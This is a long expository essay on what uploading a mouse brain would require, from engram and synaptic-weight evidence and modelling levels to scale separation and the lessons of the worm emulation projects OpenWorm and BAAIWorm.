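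Light disrupted the skill when applied immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later, according to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. The proposed explanation is that by the second day the probe marked spines that had grown spontaneously rather than through learning. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for recently enlarged synapses in a recent skill, but leaves open what happens to an old one. The probe works by activating a protein called Rac1, and *Transient Photoactivation of Rac1 Induces Persistent Structural LTP Independent of CaMKII* (2025) found that briefly activating Rac1 in hippocampal neurons made spines grow. The same method may therefore not erase a maze from the hippocampus, but the motor cortex result still stands, because the researchers saw the spines shrink there.

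Another experiment comes closer to reading out a left or right turn. Xiong, Znamenskiy and Zador (2015), in *Selective corticostriatal plasticity during acquisition of an auditory discrimination task*, trained rats to go one way for high sounds and the other way for low ones, with the rule reversed for some rats. They then cut slices from the rats' brains and electrically measured the strength of the connections from auditory cortex to the striatum. The pattern of strengths depended on which rule the rat had learned. This is encouraging for the maze because it links a choice of direction to synaptic strengths that persist after the animal dies. However, the slices were still alive, and the researchers knew where to look and had only two rules to tell apart.

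### The engram under the electron microscope

Light microscopes can show that a spine has grown, but an uploader also needs to know exactly which neurons it connects. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons that were active while mice learned, and later used three-dimensional electron microscopy to reconstruct the pathway from CA3 to CA1. The labelled cells showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, although the principle that neurons that fire together wire together predicts one. Instead, the labelled CA3 cells had gained connections through multisynaptic boutons, swellings on an axon that each contact several spines, whether or not the receiving cells had been active during learning. Some individual synapses had also grown, and mitochondria and contacts with astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal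 cell, had changed.

Other evidence from the same pathway suggests the opposite. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, a 2021 review, describes a method that makes synapses glow in different colours depending on whether both, one or neither of the neurons they connect was active during learning. After fear training, synapses between two active cells were larger and more densely packed. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* (2026) cites imaging in living mice showing that CA3 and CA1 cells that later joined the same engram were more likely to be connected before training. Learning then altered those synapses and added new ones.

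Differences in labelling and in the time since learning may explain the conflict, but this is unsettled. The role of multisynaptic boutons is also unclear. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* that the more complex of these boutons became rarer after fear training. Their earlier work suggested that young mice store a fear memory by strengthening synapses, whereas aged mice attach additional inputs to spines. A decoder trained on young mice might therefore work poorly on an old mouse.

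Someone uploading a mouse can copy every synapse, so they have less need to resolve these disputes than someone trying to decode the memory. But the findings do affect what the scan must capture. Software that recorded a bouton with three contacts as a single synapse would miss the change that Uytiepo and colleagues found. And if some connections existed before the mouse saw the maze, it would be risky to fill gaps in the scan with wiring typical of mice, because the memory may have been built on this mouse's particular wiring.

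### From the size of a synapse to its weight

An image doesn't record voltages, so modellers must infer each synaptic weight from a visible feature, and size is the leading candidate. Hoshiba and colleagues note that the volume of a spine's head correlates strongly with the area of the synapse and with the current that flows when transmitter arrives. But most of that evidence came from separate measurements on different synapses.

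In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex to measure how strongly a spike in one affected the other. They then used an electron microscope to find and measure the synapses between those neurons. Synaptic strength rose in proportion to synapse size. This is the best support so far for reading weights from images, though it covers one kind of excitatory connection in one area of cortex. Modellers would need similar calibrations for inhibitory synapses, the hippocampus and the striatum. Even these wouldn't show how a synapse's strength varies from one spike to the next.

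Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate how accurate the measurements have to be, using the rat hippocampus. Occasionally an axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, the branch on which a neuron receives signals. Both synapses have had the same incoming spikes and the same receiving cell, so they should be the same size if the brain sets synaptic strength perfectly. Any difference in size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets it.

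The two spines in such pairs were remarkably alike, with a typical variation of about 8% around their average volume. Across all the spines, the largest was about 60 times the volume of the smallest. If two sizes count as distinct when they are about two standard deviations apart, the number of distinct sizes is roughly

1 + ln(60) / (2 × 0.083) ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse. At that rate, the weights of the roughly 230 billion synapses in the earlier estimate for a mouse brain would fit into about 135 gigabytes, far less than the images needed to find them.

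By the same formula, if the software's estimate of each spine's volume had an independent error of 20%, combining it with the brain's own 8% would give a variation of about 22%. That would leave around ten distinguishable sizes, or a little over three bits. The loss might be harmless if the memory is spread over thousands of synapses and the errors average out, but a consistent bias, such as overestimating small synapses, would not average out. Bartol and colleagues also had few pairs, and their figure describes how finely the brain can set a synapse. It doesn't show how much of that precision a mouse uses to remember a maze, and choosing a goal in the labyrinth takes only six bits.

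### Could the memory be inside the cells?

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel thinks most of this work looks for memory in the wrong place. In *The physical basis of memory* (2021) and earlier writing, he argues that animals store quantities, such as distances and durations, which the brain must later retrieve and use in calculations. A mouse in the labyrinth might learn that the water port stays shut for 90 seconds. A synaptic weight changes with many aspects of experience at once, so on Gallistel's account nothing could recover the 90 seconds from it. He proposes that neurons store such numbers in molecules inside the cell, perhaps something like RNA, much as a computer stores them in memory.

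His favourite evidence comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson et al., 2014) describes training these cells in ferrets to pause their firing after a particular delay. The experimenters stimulated the cells' input fibres directly, which makes it hard to attribute the timing to a network upstream, so the cell itself seems to have learned the interval. The result is striking, but it concerns delays of a fraction of a second in a specialised cell, and remembering a route through a maze requires linking many places to different turns.

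Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, adds that synapses come and go while memories last for years, and he takes the recovery of memories in amnesic mice as further evidence against synaptic storage. But a pattern of connections can survive the replacement of individual synapses. And although the amnesic mice lost the extra strength of their synapses, they kept the preferential connections between engram cells, which are also synaptic. The experiment weakens the claim that memory is stored in synaptic strength alone, but doesn't show that it is stored in molecules.

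The most direct evidence for a molecular store of memory comes from *Aplysia*, a sea slug. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram*, Bédécarrats and colleagues (2018) gave slugs a series of tail shocks, after which a light touch made them withdraw for much longer than usual. They extracted RNA from the shocked slugs' nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. When touched, these slugs withdrew for longer than slugs given RNA from unshocked donors. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked DNA methylation, a chemical modification that helps control which genes a cell uses.

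However, the RNA transferred a general increase in sensitivity. A molecule that makes sensory neurons more excitable could produce this without carrying any information about what had happened to the donor. A convincing transfer of a maze memory would require training donor mice to different goals and showing that each recipient goes to its own donor's goal, which nobody has reported.

These views make different demands on the scan and predict different failures if the modellers copy only the wiring and the sizes of synapses:

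| Where the memory lies | What the scan must record | Likely result of copying only wiring and synapse size |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of connections | Every synapse and the two cells it joins | The upload knows the route if its weights let maze cues reach the right cells |
| Synaptic weights | Synapse size, calibrated for each type, and perhaps receptor numbers | The upload knows the route, within measurement error |
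| Excitability of individual neurons | The number and position of ion channels, the membrane pores that carry current | Some cells fire too readily or not at all, and the upload takes wrong turns |
| Molecules inside neurons | The sequence or chemical state of RNA, DNA or proteins in each relevant cell | The upload moves like a mouse but searches as if untrained |
| Astrocytes | Their shape, contacts and internal state | Unclear, because their role in storage is uncertain |

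The astrocyte row is the most speculative. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, describes groups of astrocytes that may take part in engrams but calls the findings preliminary. The molecular row would be the hardest to capture, since an electron microscope does not show RNA sequences or DNA methylation. The current evidence favours the first two rows as the way the brain stores a route through a maze, mainly because changing particular synapses changes particular learned behaviour. Excitability might well matter too, and including it does not require accepting Gallistel's argument.

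### What neuroscientists believe

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on what physically maintains long-term memories, whether one could in principle extract a memory from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and whether a preserved brain could provide enough information for an emulation. The median respondent expected a mouse emulation around 2065.

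Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that patterns of connections and synaptic strengths are the main basis of long-term memory. They did not agree on which specific features matter or at what scale, the information that would be most useful to a team designing a scan. Their median estimate of the chance of extracting any long-term memory from a static snapshot was about 40%, and their median for emulating a preserved brain was about the same.

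Many accept the synaptic view, yet the typical respondent gives the snapshot less than even odds. These positions are compatible, because someone can believe that synapses store the maze and still doubt that their shapes reveal enough about their strengths, or that anyone could interpret them without seeing the brain at work. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to remove the doubt, since neither expertise nor research background made a significant difference to respondents' views on whether structure alone would be enough. But a survey can't settle the question, and people who answer one about memory extraction may not be typical of their field.

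## Choosing how much biological detail to copy

If a mouse stores its route through a maze in the connections between its neurons and the strengths of those connections, a model might need only those and a rule for how each neuron turns incoming signals into spikes. Or it might also need the ion channels in every membrane, hundreds of neuromodulators and the chemistry inside each cell. Each addition requires more measurement and computation, so modellers want to leave out as much detail as they can while still reproducing the mouse's memories and behaviour.

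### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels at which one could model a brain, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. Higher levels are more detailed, and from level 4 onwards each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in abstract terms, as in classic AI |
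| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
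| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they sit |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Level 2 is too coarse for an upload. All mice share the same links between regions, so a model built from those links would be the same for the trained mouse and its untrained sibling. Fiala thought an emulation needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain, and other participants thought it needed at least level 5.

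Coarse models require little data, but their builders must already know what each brain region computes. A fine model that simulates individual molecules can rely on well-understood physics, but its builders would need to know the type and position of an enormous number of molecules and have a computer that could track them all.

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose levels 4 to 6, which they thought would require a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, until modellers learned which details they could leave out. The opinions of a small group in 2007 are weak evidence, but nobody has settled the question since, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard it as open.

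In a 2014 interview with the AI safety institute MIRI (*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*), neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, guessed that modellers would collect most of their data at one level of detail and go deeper only in certain places, for example to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. He thought they would probably need a full connectome and many electrical recordings, but probably not a map of every protein. Researchers would instead study proteins thoroughly in representative pieces of tissue to learn how to convert what a scan can measure into the numbers a model needs.

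Zanichelli and colleagues grade models feature by feature instead. The last column below gives the requirements of their "minimal brain emulation".

| Feature | Simplest models | Intermediate models | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Statistical rules from biological studies | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons, or broad subclasses | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
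| Neuron model | Firing rates without spikes | Point neurons | Neurons with compartments |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes, or simple learning rules | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator, such as dopamine | Several interacting systems |

Zanichelli and colleagues chose this definition to separate emulations from simulations. They didn't base it on what any task requires, and a maze may require less. A run to the water takes seconds, far too little time for the growth or loss of connections to affect it. A frozen emulation might therefore pass the maze test even though it falls short of their minimum.

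### Point neurons and compartments

The most common point neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It reduces a neuron to one changing quantity, the voltage V across its membrane, which follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t).

Here V_rest is the voltage without input, I(t) is the current arriving from synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ, typically some tens of milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V to a lower value. The current comes from the synapses:

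I(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ Σₖ s(t − tⱼₖ),

where wⱼ is the weight of synapse j, tⱼₖ is the time at which its k-th spike arrives, and s is the shape of the brief current that follows each spike.

Suppose the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest, R is 100 megaohms, τ is 20 milliseconds, and each spike resets the voltage to rest. At the junction, a left-turn neuron receives a steady 0.3 nanoamps. That current would eventually raise its voltage by 30 millivolts, so it crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(30/10) ≈ 22 milliseconds and fires about 45 times a second. A right-turn neuron receives 0.19 nanoamps, which can raise its voltage by only 19 millivolts, so it never fires, and the mouse goes left. But if the modellers overestimate the right-turn neuron's resistance by 10%, the simulated neuron will fire about 16 times a second. Even this very simple model needs the resistance and the threshold, and a connectome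 contains neither.

A point neuron also adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at the same spot. In a real neuron they arrive along branching dendrites, and a synapse far out on a branch affects the cell differently from one near the cell body. A compartment model divides the branches into short pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and calculates the current that flows between neighbouring pieces. This lets it reproduce events that begin in a single branch. For example, NMDA receptors pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so several inputs that reach one branch almost simultaneously can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Dendrites and Efficiency* cites experiments on calcium channels that can let a dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a unit that compares a weighted sum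 with a threshold cannot do.

To find out how much computation this adds, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to predict the output of one cortical neuron. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reports that the networks needed five to eight layers of artificial units. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the total at roughly 600–900 units for one neuron.

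The neuron they imitated was a detailed compartment model, so the experiment does not show that either model matches a living cell. The size of the network also depends on how exact a match one wants. Poirazi and Mel (2003) had earlier found that two layers were enough to predict a neuron's average firing rate, whereas Beniaguev and his colleagues wanted to predict the timing of individual spikes. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their seven-layer network had 9.2 million adjustable parameters, but four layers performed almost as well. A similar network in the same paper has 31 million parameters, mainly because it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

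An uploader would not have to measure nine million numbers per neuron, because the compartment model describes the same cell far more compactly. Still, the result suggests that replacing each cortical neuron with a single point neuron discards a lot of what the cell can do. Nobody knows how much of that a mouse uses to choose a turn, and ELSC leaves it to future work to determine which of these abilities the brain uses.

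### Different parts, same rhythm

A more detailed model has more parameters that could be wrong, but they may not all have to be right. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small circuit that moves part of a lobster's stomach in a steady rhythm. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and neuron properties. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range seen in living animals, and some of these had very different parameters from one another.

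This is encouraging for an uploader because many slightly inaccurate copies might still behave correctly. But it also makes matching behaviour poor evidence that the parameters are right. Tang and colleagues (2012) tested the same kind of circuit from crabs at different temperatures. Up to 23 °C, the timing of the rhythm was very similar in all the animals. Above that, the rhythm began to break down, and in crabs accustomed to cold water its timing then varied more from one animal to the next. Similarly, two mouse models that both run to the water might behave differently after a corridor is blocked or they are made less thirsty.

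If a scan does not reveal how many ion channels of each type a neuron has, using the average for similar neurons is risky. Golowasch and colleagues (2002) simulated versions of a neuron with randomly chosen channel densities and kept those that fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average densities of those versions fired three. The combinations that produced one spike lay in a curved region, and their average fell outside it. A modeller therefore needs to know how a neuron's properties vary together, which requires measuring several of them in the same cell.

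### When a model can leave something out

Whether to include ion channels or proteins depends on scale separation, that is, on whether a simpler summary can stand in for them. To put this more precisely, let x be the brain's state in full detail, with the next state given by f(I, x), as in the formal definition of emulation. Let c(x) be a summary that keeps only some features, such as voltages and synaptic weights. The summary is good enough if there is a rule F that predicts its future without consulting the discarded details:

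c(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, c(x)),

with errors no larger than the brain's own noise.

Researchers can test a summary by giving the same input to two pieces of tissue, or two runs of a very detailed model, that have the same summary but differ in the discarded details. If their spikes later differ more than repeated runs from a single state do, the summary has left out something that matters. For example, two synapses may have the same size and weight, but one has just fired repeatedly and has little transmitter left. The next spike to reach that synapse will have a weaker effect, so a summary that contains only weights fails, and adding a variable for the remaining transmitter fixes it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such short-term adaptation usually requires one to three extra variables per synapse.

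One failed summary therefore shows only that the model needs another variable. Modellers would have reason to doubt scale separation if they kept adding finer detail and the errors did not shrink.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced animals' decisions about a sensation, which shows that a small disturbance can change behaviour. A spiking model could represent that disturbance, because it includes the activity of every neuron. The model would have a serious problem if a change too small for it to represent, such as a few molecules in a different place, reliably altered the animal's choice.

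Koene told MIRI that he accepted scale separation with some reservations. In his view, the brain uses bursts of spikes and groups of neurons that carry the same signal, among other things, to make itself predictable, because its regions could not otherwise communicate reliably. A model can also replace fine detail while keeping its effects. Oláh and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained an artificial network to imitate a compartment model. The network does not represent NMDA receptors individually, but it reproduced the extra response they add to the neuron's output when inputs arrive close together, at least under the conditions the researchers tested.

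Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated how likely an emulation was to need each of a list of possible complications. They judged short-term synaptic adaptation very likely, along with undiscovered neuromodulators and ion channels. They considered signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells somewhat likely, and quantum computation very unlikely. They rated glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, only as possible, and thought that including them would increase storage at least tenfold but add less to the computing because their signals are slow. Koene agreed with most of these estimates but said he didn't know about the spinal cord, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered a likely requirement.

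The spinal cord matters because it also learns. An upload of the brain alone, attached to a generic cord, might need the equivalent of months of rehabilitation before it could move properly, so it could fail the maze test even with a perfect memory. Copying the cord would add little work, since the human cord has about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain.

### Running the route or living on as the mouse

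The maze test requires the upload to run for a few minutes at most, which a frozen emulation might manage. Its synaptic weights stay fixed, but its voltages, spikes and short-term synaptic changes continue as usual, and its neuromodulators can stay at levels typical of a thirsty, alert mouse.

An experiment on rats that Richard Morris published in 1989 gives some idea of how a frozen animal would behave. He gave rats AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors and prevents an important form of long-term strengthening of synapses in the hippocampus. The drugged rats were bad at learning where the platform was in a water maze, but rats that had learned its position before receiving the drug could still find it. Other forms of plasticity continue under AP5, so these rats weren't completely frozen, but the result suggests that recalling a place requires much less plasticity than learning it.

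Freezing the weights may even protect the upload's memory during the test. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) taught rats to fear a sound, reminded them of it a day later, and immediately used a drug to block protein synthesis in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The rats later showed much less fear of the sound, but the drug had no such effect without the reminder. Recalling the established memory had made it vulnerable to disruption again. An upload with inaccurate update rules might likewise damage its memory of the maze while using it, finding the water on its first run but getting lost by the tenth.

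A frozen emulation could not behave like the mouse for long, though, because it could not learn where the water was after the experimenters moved it, or remember in the evening what had happened that morning. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation meant to work for only a few days could ignore the birth of new neurons, which takes more than a week to matter. But existing connections appear and disappear within hours to days, and dendrites grow and retract over months. The update rules would have to cover these changes too.

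The rules appear to depend on molecules that an ordinary connectome does not show. Giese and colleagues (1998) changed one amino acid in a protein that mice use to strengthen synapses, and the mice could not learn where a hidden platform was. Graves and colleagues (2003) found that keeping mice awake for five hours right after fear training weakened their memory of where it had happened, but keeping them awake later did not. Vecsey and colleagues (2009) traced part of this kind of deficit to a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, and prevented the deficit with a drug that slows the molecule's breakdown. In people, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories but leave most old ones intact.

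Evidence from natural genetic differences is weaker. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points to a common variant of COMT, a gene whose protein breaks down dopamine. Some studies have linked the variant to better working memory, but a meta-analysis by Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò (2008) found little if any association between it and most measures of cognition. Linssen and Koene also cite studies of more than 200,000 people that connect hundreds of genetic locations to intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Many of these genes may act while the brain is growing. If so, the adult's wiring already reflects their effects, and a scan would capture those effects without anyone having to model the genes.

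The drug and sleep experiments show that changing the molecules changes learning, but not that an emulation must simulate the molecules. If sleep loss weakens memory by lowering cyclic AMP, a rule that weakens learning as hours awake increase might reproduce the effect with one extra variable. The treatments also cause large disturbances, so they reveal little about how closely an emulation's learning rules must match those of the original mouse. A person who takes a sedative for a month is still recognisably the same person, and an upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone on a drug that never wears off. But small errors could accumulate over months of learning until the upload's memories and habits differed from those the mouse would have formed.

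### Does uploading require reverse engineering?

If modellers don't know which molecular details matter, they could reverse engineer the brain by working out what each part is for and keeping whatever serves that purpose. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes they will have to. He says this means answering questions such as why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, and how those receptors help the mouse survive.

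He attributes the opposing view to the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, though he says he may have misunderstood them. In that view, emulation only requires learning how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs, mapping the connections, and running the result. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) does describe emulation this way, with builders scanning the features and connections of a brain's cells and making a model that processes signals accordingly. Hanson has also argued that because the brain evolved to process signals, it must shield them from most of the other activity in its cells, which is in effect an argument for scale separation.

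Byrnes replies that models built from the bottom up have been extraordinarily hard to get right, even for simple behaviour. For example, when a mother nurses, her oxytocin neurons fire together in a burst every few minutes, which releases milk. Although this behaviour is easy to describe and researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, they took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. A model by Rossoni and colleagues (2008) finally produced the bursts by including oxytocin and another chemical that the neurons release from their dendrites, which textbooks usually treat as the receiving end of a cell.

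Inputs can also affect some neurons for longer than an experimenter is likely to wait. An animal that becomes sick a few hours after tasting something new will avoid that taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found molecular changes in the taste cortex that begin 15–30 minutes after a new taste and last for about three hours in one case and eight in another. A researcher who considered only the last few seconds of input to such a neuron would get results that made no sense. Byrnes suspects that the brain has so many unusual components like this that characterising them all could take as much work as understanding the circuits they form.

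His most important point is that if an uploaded mouse wanders aimlessly, its builders will not know whether they missed a receptor, misjudged the synaptic weights or omitted a slow chemical process. If they understood what each circuit was supposed to do, they could look for the faulty one.

The oxytocin example also supports Hanson's approach. The model that finally worked was built from the bottom up, and its bursts arose from the properties of its neurons once those included the right chemicals. The researchers had lacked an accurate description of the cells, which Hanson's approach also requires. Such descriptions are largely reusable. If a type of neuron follows the same rules in every mouse, researchers need to work them out only once, however long that takes. They can also check the model against recordings from living mice as they build it.

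Koene's position lies between the two. He told MIRI that the 2008 roadmap concentrated on scanning and neglected system identification, the task of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. He proposed dividing a piece of tissue into small parts, measuring what each does to its signals, and checking whether the reassembled parts behave like the original tissue. He cited Ted Berger's artificial hippocampus, which reproduces how a piece of tissue transforms patterns of spikes, as an example of a component that engineers have already modelled. Researchers using this approach need to know which signals matter, but not why evolution arranged them that way.

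For the mouse, Byrnes seems to be right that someone will have to understand the circuits well enough to find faults in the model. The team need not understand everything, and it can learn enough even if the test mouse's goal is kept secret. It can practise on mice whose mazes it knows, using all existing neuroscience on place cells and habits, and then apply the finished method unchanged to the test mouse. If the method works, the team will have shown that it understood enough, even if nobody can say what the oxytocin receptors are for.

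### Letting tests set the fidelity

Linssen and Koene propose to decide how much detail is enough by testing what the emulation can do. They define fidelity as the degree to which an emulation's characteristics match those of the original, measured across many tests. Some tests would compare neural activity, such as firing rates and the intervals between spikes, and others would compare behaviour, such as performance in mazes. The emulation should match the original's weaknesses too, so an emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia, and an upload of a mouse that was slow to find the water should be equally slow to find it.

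The tests would also apply to choices unrelated to biology. A computer advances a model in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. If the steps are too long, neurons can fire in unison for purely numerical reasons. A modeller can also merge the thousands of compartments in a detailed neuron into a few, but the error increases gradually as the number falls, and there is no established rule for where to stop. With suitable tests, the team could run versions of the same model that need different amounts of computation and choose the one that needs the least while still matching the mouse.

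For the maze, the team could start with a working upload and remove one feature at a time until it no longer finds the water. This would replace a dispute about principles with measurements, but the team would need a working upload first. Features that seem unnecessary one by one may also matter in combination. For example, if either of two kinds of plasticity can support a new memory, removing one does no harm, but removing both prevents the memory from forming. Linssen and Koene warn that small effects can add up, and regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

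Testing also has to begin while the mouse is alive, because the scan destroys the animal. If the mouse has only been tested in the labyrinth, the experimenters will have no other behaviour to compare with the upload's. To show that the upload still has the mouse's individual character, they would need earlier records of how the mouse explored, what frightened it and how quickly it learned. Ideally they would have several records of each, since a mouse's behaviour varies from day to day.

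No one has tested any of the features below in an upload, so the entries are judgments from the evidence so far. "Lasting individuality" means the upload keeps learning and behaving as the original mouse would have, for weeks or longer.

| Feature | Maze test | Lasting individuality |
|---|---|---|
| This mouse's connections | Needed | Needed |
| Synaptic weights | Needed | Needed |
| Differences between cell types | Needed, at least between excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Needed |
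| Short-term synaptic adaptation | Probably needed | Needed |
| Dendritic compartments | Unknown | Unknown, but more likely because learning can depend on events in single branches |
| Each neuron's own excitability | Unknown; values estimated from its type might do | Probably needed |
| Neuromodulators | Probably needed, but a fixed thirsty and alert state might do | Needed, with levels that change and interact |
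| Long-term update rules | Not needed | Needed |
| Growth and loss of connections | Not needed | Needed |
| Gene activity and protein synthesis | Probably not needed | Effects needed; unknown whether simpler rules can replace the molecules |
| Glia | Unknown | Unknown |
| This mouse's spinal cord | Unknown; a generic cord might do | Probably needed for learned movements |
| Quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

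## What attempts on worms and flies have shown

Work on worms and flies can show how far a model gets with only some of these features. Researchers have mapped the entire nervous systems of both, and several teams have turned the maps into running models. How much we can conclude from each model depends on what its builders measured, what they assumed, and what they adjusted until the result looked right. For an upload, it also matters whether the model reproduced anything an individual animal had learned.

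### The worm: a map without an emulation

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. In 1986 White and colleagues published a map of its 302 neurons, traced by eye through electron microscope images of thin slices. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost about $16,500 a neuron, or about $5 million for the whole worm. Forty years later, the field still has no model of the worm that it accepts as an emulation.

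The map leaves out much of what a model needs. It shows which cells each synapse joins, but not whether the synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire spikes as mouse neurons do. Their voltage changes smoothly, and the amount of transmitter they release changes with it, so modellers can't use a standard spiking neuron. They need to know how each cell responds to current. Measuring this means getting an electrode into a cell a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and physiologists have done so for only a small fraction of the worm's 302 neurons.

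The map also does not describe any particular worm, because White and colleagues combined slices from several animals. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) later reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages and found enough differences in their synapses to call each brain partly unique.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to build a whole digital worm from published data. Its contributors simulated a detailed body with muscles and surrounding fluid, and wrote software that runs the worm's wiring with neuron models of varying complexity. The body could crawl and swim, but mainly because the programmers drove its muscles with a pattern of activity written in advance, so its movements were little evidence about the brain model. Timothy Busbice, one of the project's founders, built a better-known offshoot by connecting a Lego robot to a simple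 model of the worm's wiring. The robot's distance sensor stimulated the neurons that respond to a touch on the nose, and signals meant for the muscles turned the wheels. The robot backed away from walls, but a two-wheeled robot in a room can do little else that looks like behaviour, and Busbice had decided which signals turned which wheel.

BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is much more detailed. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each as a compartment model with a realistic shape. Electrical recordings were available for only a handful of cell types, so the team assumed that the other neurons resembled these. They then adjusted the synaptic weights until activity in pairs of simulated neurons was about as correlated as in the same pairs in living worms, and fitted the link between the motor neurons and the body's 96 muscles.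 The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do.

BAAIWorm shows that a model constrained by a lot of biological data can steer a realistic body. Its match with the worm's activity is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because many different sets of weights can produce the same correlations, just as many versions of the lobster circuit produced the same rhythm. Zanichelli and colleagues argue more generally that recording neurons often isn't enough to determine a model's parameters, and that researchers need to disturb the neurons and see what follows.

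### Signals that the wiring does not show

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms while a microscope recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head. By combining recordings from many worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. For each pair they measured whether activating the first neuron changed the activity of the second, in which direction, how strongly and how fast.

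The results differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Some neurons responded even though no synapse connected them to the activated cell. Neuropeptides probably carried these signals. Neurons release these molecules from packets called dense-core vesicles, and the molecules can drift to cells some distance away. Many of the responses were missing in mutant worms that could not release the vesicles properly. Some responses took less than a second, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust background activity. The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than anatomy did.

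This is a potential problem for any plan to run a mouse upload with its neuromodulators held at levels typical of a thirsty, alert animal. If neuropeptides carry particular messages between particular cells within a second, no fixed level can replace them. The problem may be smaller in mice, because a worm has so few neurons that it may use chemical signals for jobs that dedicated circuits do in a mouse. Nobody has made a comparable map of a mouse brain to check. A scan could also recover some of these signals, because Randi and colleagues often found that the responding cell had a receptor for a neuropeptide that the activated cell makes. An electron microscope does not show those receptors, but a scan that also labels molecules might.

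Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue that biologists should now measure the worm's parts systematically and build the model from them. They consider the existing data on wiring, gene activity and neural activity impressive but too small for a whole-worm model, and hard to combine because they come from different worms. They propose activating single neurons and groups of neurons in living worms while imaging the responses throughout the nervous system, then using each measured relation between input and output as one piece of a simulation. Researchers would also map the wiring and molecules of the same worms afterwards, using expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses and labelled proteins. This would let them learn how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour.

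To check the model, the researchers would remove an ion channel from the simulated worm, predict what should change, and compare the prediction with a living worm whose genes they had edited to remove the same channel. This is a stricter test than checking whether the simulated worm crawls towards food, because nobody could have tuned the model in advance to pass it.

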